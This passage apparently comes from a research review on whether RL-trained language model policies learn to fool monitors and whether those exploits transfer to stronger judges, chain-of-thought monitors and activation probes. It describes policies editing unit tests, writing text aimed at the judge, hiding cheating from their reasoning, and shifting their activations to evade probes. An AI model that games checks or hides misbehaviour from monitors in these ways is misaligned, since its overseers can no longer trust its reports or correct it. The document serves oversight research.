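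If a policy fools a monitor it never trained against, the exploit must come from elsewhere, and one likely source is training against a different monitor. An exploit learned against one monitor transfers if it also works on another.

The weighted average used earlier for false acceptance rates also shows how transfer works. The training monitor determines which kinds of faulty output become common, and the deployed monitor's acceptance rate for those kinds determines how many get past it. Suppose a deployed monitor accepts 5 percent of a policy's faulty outputs, and training against a different monitor then makes nearly all of them one kind. If the deployed monitor accepts that kind 60 percent of the time, its false acceptance rate rises to about 60 percent. If it accepts that kind only 1 percent of the time, the rate falls to about 1 percent, and training has made the policy easier to catch.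 A test of transfer therefore needs the deployed monitor's false acceptance rate before and after training.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

A small change to a picture that makes one image classifier mislabel it often fools other classifiers too, even if they have a different design and learned from different samples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that this happens because classifiers that learn from the same kind of data tend to rely on the same brittle features, so an input that exploits such a feature in one classifier also works on the others. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may share brittle features as well.

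Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of the most accurate models also served as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A weak policy can therefore get some faulty answers past a stronger monitor without training against any monitor.

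Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same errors when picking the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, a judge that is normally wrong 8 percent of the time is wrong about 60 percent of the time when another judge is wrong on the same question. The correlation stayed high after the researchers adjusted for how hard the questions were for smaller models.

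However, the average correlation between frontier judges and small open models was only 0.07. By the same arithmetic, a small judge's mistake raises a frontier judge's chance of being wrong only from about 11 to 14 percent. Shared errors are a good reason to expect transfer between frontier judges, but a poor one to expect it from a small judge to a frontier judge. None of the answers in this study came from a policy trained to fool a judge, so the correlations could be quite different for answers that did.

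Transfer isn't inevitable in theory either. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which two kinds of simple model are both easy to fool, but examples that fool one don't fool the other. In Go, the adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat a transformer-based program until it had trained against that program too. Known exploits can also fail on other judges. Lyu and colleagues took 13 of their 14 kinds of worthless answer from an earlier collection of exploits. They didn't train against one judge because it accepted the answers so rarely.

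Transfer seems more likely if one monitor learned by imitating the other (distillation). The imitator may copy the original's blind spots, and a policy that finds them in the imitator has also found them in the original. But distillation copies unevenly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a hidden habit of refusing certain requests passed only weakly to a model that learned from the original's text, and much more strongly to one that learned from its output probabilities. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that when inputs are made to fool a small image classifier, the share that also fool the larger classifier it imitates varies considerably.

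### From a 4-billion-weight judge to GPT-4.1

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a policy against a small judge, and the policy's outputs fooled much larger judges. The tasks were ordinary user requests with no single correct answer. The model gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of the scored answers.

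Some of these judges learned only to output the score. Others, the reasoning judges, also learned to reproduce the large model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the reasoning judges for scores close to the large model's, but this second stage mainly taught them to format their scores correctly.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which trained with GRPO on a small judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps. The reasoning judge in the main experiment had 4 billion weights, half as many as the policy, so it's no surprise that the policy could fool it. The gold standard, used on 1,000 new requests, was a model with 120 billion weights, fifteen times as many as the policy. The policy never received a score from this model during training.

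Training against judges that gave only a score led to ordinary overoptimization. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score from their own judge, while the 120B model's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion weights, delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried. The exploits didn't transfer to the 120B model, which gave lower scores as the answers got worse.

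When the policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge, the scores it received from the 120B model rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, and then much faster. But the 120B model was giving high scores to outputs that didn't do what the user had asked. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout, which combined needless refusals, text aimed at the judge instead of the user, and praise for the policy's own response.

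The judges' instructions already warned about content written to get a high score, because the researchers had seen such outputs in earlier trials. The researchers then rewrote the 120B model's instructions several times to target this particular pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

The gold standard in this experiment was itself a monitor, so a higher score could mean either that the policy had improved or that the tricks that fooled the training monitor also fooled this one. Only reading the outputs showed which had happened. The same problem could affect any experiment that uses a stronger model as its gold standard, including several described earlier.

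The strategy also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The benchmark uses a different judge and different requests from the training setup, and its judge compares answers instead of scoring each one. On 250 creative writing requests, the 8B policy scored 89.6 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 92.4 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5.

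On 500 harder requests, many of them about software or mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1 percent. The baseline there was o3-mini, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The policy still ranked just above Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same policy against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The resulting policy scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder requests, nearly level with o3 on both. Its outputs misstated the user's request to the judge, which tended to fool GPT-4.1. This policy may have done so much better on the harder requests because the benchmark also compares pairs of answers, but the 8B judge was also larger.

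### What made these exploits carry over

The reasoning judge may simply have agreed more closely with the 120B model. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the 120B model and whether policies trained against it ended up with high scores from that model.

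| Training judge | Agreement with the 120B model | High final scores from the 120B model? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, score only, given grading criteria written by the 120B model | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Yes |

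A judge's agreement with the 120B model can't explain whether exploits transferred. The 14B judge with grading criteria agreed with the 120B model more than the distilled 4B judge did, but the exploits learned by policies trained against it didn't transfer. Training against a judge that reasoned before scoring wasn't enough for transfer either. The two judges without distillation learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and policies trained against them got high scores only from those judges. Using an unmodified Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge also led to only limited gains under the 120B model.

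The length of the copied reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8B judge on shorter reasoning from the 120B model. A judge that used about 43 tokens per verdict produced policies that clearly overoptimized, and one that used about 200 did better. On average, policies from both scored lower with the 120B model than policies from the full version, which used about 980 tokens. But the two judges with shorter reasoning also agreed less with the 120B model, so reasoning length may not be the whole cause.

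These results fit two explanations. The distilled judges may have copied the large model's blind spots, or they may have caught the cruder exploits, so that the policy had to keep searching until it found one that would fool almost any judge. The sudden improvement after 700 steps and the success against GPT-4.1, which none of the small judges had imitated, both fit the second explanation. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. Testing the same outputs on judges from several other companies would help separate the two explanations.

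The search was also long. A full run sampled at least 1.2 million outputs, at 1,024 or more per step, which is over ten times as many as a full run of Wong and colleagues' coding experiment. A shorter run would have ended before use of the exploit rose sharply.

The starting policy also mattered. Policies that began as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B didn't perform as well, and Liu and colleagues think this is due to differences between the starting models. Exposure would be one such difference if Llama was more likely to produce the right kind of output before training.

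### Larger judges given the same answers

Liu and colleagues' 120B model had shaped the judge that the policy trained against, but the held-out judges in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment had no such link to training. The researchers took answers from the first three runs in which a 4B policy had trained against Qwen3 235B, and gave them to three larger judges with the same instructions. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had fallen by 43 percent during training, and the held-out judges' accuracy fell by nearly as much.

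| Judge | Weights | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 34% | 19 to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 33% | 14 to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 754 billion | 30% | 12 to 48% |

As with Qwen3 235B, accuracy would have fallen somewhat anyway because the policy cheated more often after training. But DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 had caught 84 and 87 percent of cheating before training, almost as high as their overall accuracy, so more of the same cheating would have lowered their accuracy by only about 3 and 5 percentage points. The measured falls are far larger, which suggests that the cheating itself had become harder for these judges to recognize. GLM 5.1 had missed a third of the cheating before training, so more of the same cheating would have lowered its accuracy by about 18 points without any transfer, and the interval for its measured fall includes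 that value.

Kimi K2.5 has about 250 times as many weights as the policy, so this result is some of the best evidence that a weak policy can fool a much stronger monitor without training against it. But it comes from only three runs, and the intervals are wide. All the judges also used the same instructions, which may have given them a common weakness. Wong and colleagues caution that the result could have arisen because the judges or instructions weren't strong enough.

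Zhou found a similar pattern with mathematics answers. The 4B policy had trained on the verdicts of Qwen3-4B, and Zhou then gave its answers to four larger judges. The answers were wrong about as often after training as before, so a change in the policy's error rate can't explain the results. The table includes the depth of fooling that Wang uses, which is the rise in the false acceptance rate as a share of the largest possible rise.

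| Judge | False acceptance rate before | After | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

The exploits worked less well on larger Qwen judges, but even the 14B judge ended up accepting three quarters of the wrong answers. Being from a different model family protected the Llama judge but hardly helped the Gemma judge. These judges were lenient from the start, so the results may not carry over to a monitor that initially catches nearly everything.

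In another of Zhou's experiments, the effect appeared only when the policy had learned to fool its training judge. Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, and Qwen3-4B then judged the answers from three of the runs. Qwen3-4B's false acceptance rate rose from 35 percent to 62 and 64 percent in the two runs where the policy had learned to fool its judge, and stayed flat in the third, where it hadn't.

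Training against several judges at once may even make exploits transfer better, since an answer that has to satisfy different judges can't rely on the quirks of just one. When Zhou rewarded the 4B policy only for answers that the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted, the false acceptance rate of the held-out Qwen3-14B rose from 56 to 85 percent, compared with 77 percent after training against one judge. The two figures come from test sets of different sizes, so the comparison is rough.

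### Exploits that worked on only one judge

Some exploits hardly transferred. Wang took wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted during training and scored them with Llama 3.2 3B, without further training. For answers that had fooled the weakest judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, the depth was 0.05 with the smaller policy and −0.18 with the larger one. The negative value means the Llama judge accepted these answers less often than it had accepted the policy's wrong answers before training. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges transferred better, with depths from 0.07 to 0.36, although the figures for the 7B judge include some correct answers that the automatic marking had misread as wrong.

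Perhaps a weak judge accepts answers because of quirks that other judges don't share, while an answer has to be more generally convincing to get past a good judge. The errors don't clearly support this. In samples of 40 accepted answers per judge, the first mistake was an arithmetic slip in 10 answers for the 1.5B judge, 12 for the 3B judge and 9 for the 7B judge. Llama 3.2 3B was only slightly more accurate than the 1.5B judge before training, so this is a weak test of whether exploits carry over to a much stronger monitor.

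The same Llama judge looked robust or vulnerable depending on which training run produced the answers. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) likewise reports that, in red-teaming of control protocols, a monitor's measured strength depends on which attack policy the evaluators use.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a case where stronger monitors caught many exploits. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, rose sharply, while scores from a panel of three stronger models rose much less and levelled off. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge instead, its scores stayed close to the panel's. The panel still rejected between 15 and 28 percent of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly counted as met, but this share didn't grow during training.

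The training judge's scores and the panel's may have stayed close because a better judge left the policy less to exploit. They would also stay close if the policy found an exploit that worked on both. Liu and colleagues' policy thoroughly fooled GPT-OSS-120B, and the same kind of output fooled GPT-4.1, so one exploit can work on more than one model. Agreement between the judge and the panel is therefore reassuring only if someone checks the outputs in a way that doesn't depend on a similar model.

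## When the policy shapes the evidence the monitor sees

The policy often writes the record that the monitor reads. Even a monitor that is better than the policy at every relevant task can accept a faulty output if nothing it reads distinguishes that output from a good one. In that case more skill won't help, and the monitor needs more information.

Suppose an expert accountant audits 100 shops using only the books their managers keep. Ten of the managers are stealing. In the first year, eight of them leave a gap in their books, and the auditor finds all eight. The managers learn from this, and in the second year all 100 sets of books balance, although ten managers are still stealing. The auditor can now say only that each manager has a 10 percent chance of being a thief. A better auditor could learn nothing more from the same books, but even a novice could learn more by counting the cash.

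Youden's J (one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate) lets us put a number on this limit. For any monitor that sees only the record,

J ≤ total variation distance between the records of good outputs and those of faulty outputs

Suppose we divide all possible records into two groups, then take the share of good outputs whose records fall in the first group and subtract the share of faulty outputs whose records do. The distance is the largest difference any such division can give. In the first year, the books balance for every honest manager and for 20 percent of the thieves, so J can be at most 0.8. In the second year the distance is zero, so no auditor can do better than guessing.

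The record a monitor sees limits how much cheating it can catch, and the monitor's skill determines how close it gets to that limit. The judges in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment read only finished answers, but those answers contained the cheating, so a good enough judge could have caught it. Training the policy can lower the limit itself by changing what the record contains.

A dishonest manager's false books have to agree with each other and with any outside records, so a poor forger will make mistakes that an expert auditor notices. A weak policy may be a poor forger, but it often only needs to leave something out. In jessicat's Sudoku example, the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had the rest of its grid, however good the overseer was at Sudoku.

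### Monitors that read the policy's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can reveal intentions that the answer doesn't show. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much reading it helps a monitor catch misbehavior.

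The policy was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It was training on programming tasks where it had to change a codebase until the unit tests passed, and it discovered two general ways to get around the tests. The researchers could identify both afterwards with a simple text search, so they had reliable labels for the cheating. The monitor was GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer than the policy, prompted to look for cheating.

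GPT-4o caught 60 percent of this cheating when it saw only the policy's actions and final outputs, and 95 percent when it also saw the reasoning. The actions were enough to identify the cheating, since a text search could find it there, but GPT-4o often missed it. The policy's reasoning often stated the plan outright, so the monitor needed less skill.

The monitor still needed some capability. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught only 12 percent with the same full record, partly because it often gave no verdict. Baker and colleagues also describe two cases that GPT-4o missed. In both, GPT-4o identified what the policy had done but judged it acceptable, in one case because the program also contained some working code.

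Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways that reading a policy's reasoning can fail. The reasoning may not contain the relevant information, so no monitor can extract it. Or the information may be there in a form that a particular monitor can't interpret, as when a policy reasons in French and the monitor can process only English. If a second monitor succeeds with the same text, the first one wasn't capable enough, but if every monitor fails, the information may be missing or nobody may have built a good enough monitor yet.

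Baker and colleagues found that written reasoning is also less useful for catching simple tricks that rely on formatting or on phrases that a reward model happens to score highly. Many of the exploits that small policies learned against larger judges were of this kind. A policy can learn such a trick without representing why it works, so its reasoning may contain no sign of the exploit.

### A penalty on the reasoning

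Since the monitor worked so well, Baker and colleagues tried using it in training. They gave similar programming tasks to a different reasoning model, which they describe only as non-frontier. The policy could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as edited but failed at least one of the original tests.

The policy first trained with a reward for passing the tests and no penalty from the monitor. It cheated more and more, and described the cheating in its reasoning. By halfway through training, the monitor, GPT-4o, detected nearly all of the cheating from the policy's reasoning, without seeing its actions. The monitor hadn't changed; it detected more because the policy's reasoning had become more explicit about the cheating.

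The researchers then trained the policy again, this time rewarding it only if it passed the tests and its reasoning didn't trigger the monitor. This policy solved more problems honestly than the first one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to almost zero. In one example, the policy's reasoning covers a few approaches and some files to check, and then the policy changes a test so that it passes.

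Cheating solutions with innocent-looking reasoning get more reward under this penalty than other cheating solutions, so training makes them more common. Baker and colleagues call the result obfuscated reward hacking and say they were the first to demonstrate it experimentally.

They also used the monitor to screen outputs after training, drawing up to 32 solutions to each problem until one passed. Early in training, the penalized policy produced more honest solutions than the policy trained without the penalty, and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, accepted cheating rose quickly for the penalized policy and stayed low for the other. Halfway through, the unpenalized policy often couldn't produce a single solution that passed, because its reasoning revealed the cheating, while the penalized policy always could. The researchers could see when accepted cheating began to rise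 only because they had a separate way to identify it. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen the warnings disappear and might reasonably have concluded that the policy had stopped cheating.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a weaker policy can fool a more capable monitor. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the frontier policy, and Baker and colleagues don't report how it compared with the policy they penalized. The result is about what the monitor could see: a much stronger model reading the same innocent-looking reasoning might have done no better, but GPT-4o could probably have caught at least some of the cheating if it had also seen the edits to the tests. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cheating this simple could go undetected only because the monitor didn't see the policy's actions.

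More complicated cheating may be harder to hide, because a policy may need to work it out in writing. That would help a monitor watching a weak policy, which can do less without written reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to shrink as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

Keeping the penalty off the reasoning may not fully protect it either. Baker and colleagues warn that training the answers could also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Wong and colleagues cite later evidence that penalties based only on outputs may have this effect. Even using a monitor to find and repair loopholes creates a slight pressure against mentioning them, because the loopholes that remain are the ones the policy exploits without saying so.

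### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a case where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

During training, words associated with reward hacking appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

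These percentages measure different things, but a hypothetical example puts them on one scale. Suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts over a given number of tasks, 11 of them without mention, and that the 26 percent rise reflects the true number of shortcuts. By the end, it would take 126 shortcuts over the same number of tasks, 46 without mention and 80 openly. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10 percent. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought that the problem had more than halved.

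Google compared this with a similar run in which whatever assigned the penalty could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence is limited because it comes from a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, and because Google inferred the rise in shortcuts from features of the solutions. As with Baker and colleagues' experiment, the figures don't show whether the monitor was more capable than the policy. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

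The effect was also less complete than in Baker and colleagues' experiment, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Policies may differ in how easily they learn to keep things out of their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models tend to score higher than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models control their chains of thought.

### Probes that read internal activations

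Probes are appealing because they read the policy's internal activations. A policy can leave a sentence out of its written reasoning, but it can't answer without computing something, and the activations taken together contain everything that goes into the answer.

In practice a probe reads only part of this, often a single layer of the network. Another weakness, Baker and colleagues point out, is that each model represents an idea with different patterns of activations, whereas a word such as "elephant" means much the same in any model's reasoning. Training changes these patterns too, so a probe built for the starting policy may misread the later one.

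Wong and colleagues tested this in their coding task. Their main probe was trained to recognize deception from layer 22 of the policy's 36 layers. On a test set of coding answers, it caught 51 percent of the cheating and wrongly flagged 9.6 percent of the acceptable answers. At those rates, and with the same rewards and penalties as for the judge, cheating would earn about 1.97 on average. An honest attempt would earn about 1.26 at the point where cheating usually began to rise sharply, so the policy could earn more by cheating even if the probe never got worse.

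To find out what the policy learned, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on each answer twice, once with the trained policy's activations and once with those of the original policy reading the same text. If a cheating answer scores low with the original activations, the text itself gets past the probe, which they call semantic evasion. If the score is lower with the trained policy's activations, the policy now represents the same text differently. They call this change in score representation drift, so an answer that scores 0.7 with the original activations and 0.4 with the trained policy's has a drift of −0.3.

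In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, with the policy writing kinds of cheating programs that the probe already tended to miss. Drift appeared only after cheating had become common, and it averaged −0.24 (95 percent interval −0.37 to −0.12). Testing only the final policy would not have revealed this order. The policy could not see the probe's workings and received only an ordinary penalty when the probe flagged an answer.

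The researchers also built a more specialized probe from cheating answers that policies had written in three unmonitored runs. It was 93.5 percent accurate before training. When they repeated those runs with this probe as a penalty, no policy ended up cheating and there was no drift. In seven more runs with different random seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the weaker probe. The policies' activations had moved away from what the probe detected even though cheating hadn't taken over.

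### Did the policies learn to fool the probe?

Wong and colleagues interpret the drift as evasion that the policies learned because of the penalty. Their evidence is that the drift was concentrated in the layer the probe read and in nearby layer 18. Layer 9 showed no drift, and layers 27 and 35 shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

A researcher from the Obfuscation Atlas, an earlier project that trained models against deception probes, proposes a different explanation, that training on answers that cheat changes how the policy represents cheating. If the policy no longer represents cheating as deceptive, a deception probe has less to detect, whether or not training used the probe.

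To test this, the researcher measured how the probe's score changed on cheating answers and gave the policies a quiz about whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable.

| Training | Change in probe score | Quiz answers endorsing the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
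| Imitating answers from the policies that evaded the probe | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Imitating disguised cheating written by the original policy | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

About two thirds of the shift appeared without any probe in training. Imitation alone reproduced the full shift, but the imitated answers came from policies that had trained against the probe. The last row involved no probe or reinforcement learning at any stage, and it still shows about half of the shift. The researcher suggests that the probe penalty has an extra effect because it leads policies to write sneakier programs, and training on those programs changes the policy's view of cheating more.

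This explanation also accounts for the concentration in layer 22. The probe already detected deception best there, so a change in how the policy regards cheating should show up most clearly in that layer. But the researcher also found a large shift in layer 27, with or without a probe, which is hard to reconcile with the slight shift in the opposite direction that Wong and colleagues measured there.

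Some of Wong and colleagues' other results fit the alternative explanation less well. In the seven new runs with the specialized probe, the activations shifted by −0.32 even though the penalty kept cheating down, so the policy had few successful cheating answers to learn from. When the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them, some policies still learned to cheat, but their activations didn't drift. The largest drift, −0.62, came from runs where the policy had stopped trying to solve the problems and avoided the penalty with useless answers, such as a program that returned its input. These policies weren't cheating on the tests, so a more favorable view of cheating can't easily explain why their activations moved so far. Some of the drift may well come from a change in how the policy regards cheating, and more from the penalty.

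The probe becomes worse at catching cheating whatever the cause, and the researcher who disputes the interpretation agrees. The cause matters most for a probe that developers keep out of training. If penalties alone caused the drift, such a probe would keep working. But the shift of −0.17 in policies that had never trained against a probe suggests that a probe kept out of training could still lose accuracy as the policy learns to cheat.

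## What makes a monitor hold up under training

A policy learns to fool a monitor during training only if it produces a faulty output, the monitor accepts it, and the update reinforces that output more than honest work. The fault must also have some feature that the policy can reproduce on other prompts. Researchers have tried to interrupt each of these steps, though rarely with a monitor much stronger than the policy.

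### Errors without a pattern

A policy can't learn to reproduce a monitor's errors if they follow no pattern. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, simulated monitors that erred at random 10 or 30 percent of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as the real judge and probe.

The rewards help explain why the 90 percent monitor worked. Passing the tests earned 3.0, compiling earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3.0. This monitor caught nine in ten cheating programs, so

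average reward for cheating = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.80

By the time cheating usually took off, the policy could solve about 35 percent of its problems, and the monitor wrongly flagged one honest attempt in ten:

average reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

The same arithmetic works for any monitor in this task. Let s be the share of problems the policy solves, w the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing the tests, and J the monitor's Youden's J. Honest work then pays better on average when

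s + w × J > 1

For the 90 percent monitor, J is 0.8 and the sum is 1.15. For the Qwen3 235B judge, the sum was 0.99 before training and fell as the policy learned to evade the judge. A random monitor's J, by contrast, never changes.

But average reward can't be the whole explanation, since the 70 percent monitor did no worse than the judge with a sum of only 0.75.

Nobody can deploy these monitors, because building one requires the true labels. But errors may not have to be strictly random to be fairly harmless. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One of their graders accepted a wrong answer whenever a hash (an arbitrary number computed from the question and answer) fell in a fixed range covering 35 percent of values. Its verdict on a given answer never changed,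 but its errors had no meaningful pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent of those to new questions. The policy had memorized individual wrong answers that the grader happened to accept, which didn't help it on new questions.

Errors about one kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. During training, a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about capitals of former states. Afterwards, the model refused to name 98 percent of the other former-state capitals it had known. It refused only 50 percent when Yue and Vance instead used a correct answer key with enough random rejections to make the model abstain as often overall. These errors were false rejections, but false acceptances with a recognizable pattern should spread the same way.

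The difference may also settle part of a dispute over how noise in a verifier affects reinforcement learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training tolerates up to 20 percent noise, and another in which it amplifies the verifier's false acceptances. Egashira and colleagues point out that experiments on noise typically flip labels at random. The reassuring results from these experiments may therefore not apply to a real judge.

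### Penalties, thresholds and screening

Developers can also change how they use a monitor. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for passing the tests. Under the small penalties, the policy kept cheating and was occasionally penalized, without first learning to evade the monitor. This is consistent with the sum for the judge, which falls to about 0.67 when w is 0.5.

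Larger penalties suppressed cheating better but increased the pressure to evade the monitor. When the monitor's penalties were larger relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but the policy's activations moved somewhat further from what the probe detected (a correlation of −0.24 between penalty size and drift, where negative drift means more evasion).

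The heaviest setting doubled the penalty and made it grow in proportion to the monitor's score, and 40 percent of those runs collapsed into useless answers. When almost every answer in a group receives some penalty, a program that does nothing can get a higher reward than an honest attempt that fails, just because it avoids the penalty. GRPO then reinforces the useless program. Such collapses were otherwise uncommon, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs.

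Lowering the flagging threshold makes the monitor accept fewer faulty outputs. The table shows the general deception probe's results at three thresholds on the coding task.

| Threshold | Cheating caught | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High | 13% | 0.8% |
| Standard | 51% | 9.6% |
| Low | 88% | 39.7% |

Moving from the standard threshold to the low one cuts the share of cheating that the probe misses from 49 to 12 percent. J rises only from 0.41 to 0.48, because the probe also flags many more acceptable answers. Wong and colleagues recommend accepting these extra false positives to catch more cheating, and find that monitors that catch more cheating suppress it better.

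A low threshold can weaken the probe unnoticed. In one run with a low threshold, the probe flagged about 60 percent of answers early on, and cheating never took hold. By step 400 it flagged almost nothing. The run looked like a complete success, but the share of known cheating answers the probe caught had fallen from 89 to 48 percent. The policy had changed its activations to avoid false alarms, which also made the probe worse at recognizing real cheating.

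When the monitor was a probe, screening out flagged outputs prevented drift, but policies still learned kinds of cheating that the probe had always missed. Screening didn't help when the monitor was a judge.

Screening wasn't safe even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues discarded every answer that truly counted as cheating, cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. Some programs replaced the tests but also solved the problem, and others wrote their own tests and failed them. Neither kind met the definition of cheating, so both stayed in the training data and the habit of replacing tests spread. A penalty would have discouraged that habit, whereas discarding answers only avoided rewarding it.

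### Easier problems

Choosing easier problems raises s, the rate at which the policy solves them honestly, which makes honest work more competitive with cheating without changing the monitor. This matters most for problems the policy never solves. On those, s is zero, so if the penalty equals the reward for passing, cheating beats an honest failure under any monitor that makes mistakes.

Wong and colleagues compared three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained policy solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of problems. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60 percent of runs on the easiest. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. To check whether the easiest set only delayed cheating, they doubled those runs to 800 steps, and the results barely changed. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited judges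 only on hard problems.

Training on the easier set didn't reduce performance here. Policies trained on it solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems, apparently because they cheated less and so kept more of their programming ability. That might not hold for a developer trying to push a policy beyond what it can already do, since such a policy needs some problems it usually fails. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests didn't clearly solve this problem. When Wong and colleagues tried it, cheating began only slightly later, and the difference could have been chance.

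### Combining the changes

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to their medical and biography tasks, where the original monitors had little effect. They lowered the thresholds and replaced some hard training examples with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge and used the probes for screening instead of penalties.

In the medical task, the improved probe reduced agreement with patients' wrong suggestions by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and the improved judge reduced it by 23.2. Both brought it down to about the level of policies that earned no partial credit for such agreement. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge. At its new threshold, the probe flagged 75 percent of the sycophantic answers in a test set but also 48 percent of the others, so screening with it would discard a large share of good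 training data.

The biography task rewarded both detail and accuracy, but gave detail double weight. The table shows what the policies wrote after training.

| Training | Detail score (0 to 1) | Claims the reference supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 23% |
| Equal weights, no monitor | 0.37 | 49% |
| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 11% |
| With original judge | 0.93 | 9% |
| With improved judge | 0.40 | 32% |
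| With original probe | 0.93 | 10% |
| With improved probe | 0.88 | 11% |

The improved judge stopped the policy from padding biographies with invented facts, which required both a lower threshold and greater capability. Policies trained with equal weights were still considerably more accurate, so the judge didn't fully make up for the flawed reward.

The improved probe still failed. It had caught 68 percent of faulty biographies in a test before training, but it caught only about 30 percent after the policy began to invent facts. Screening and easier examples, which had helped in the medical task, made the probe's results slightly worse here. Lowering a monitor's threshold does little if the monitor can't detect the new faults.

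### A critic trained alongside the policy

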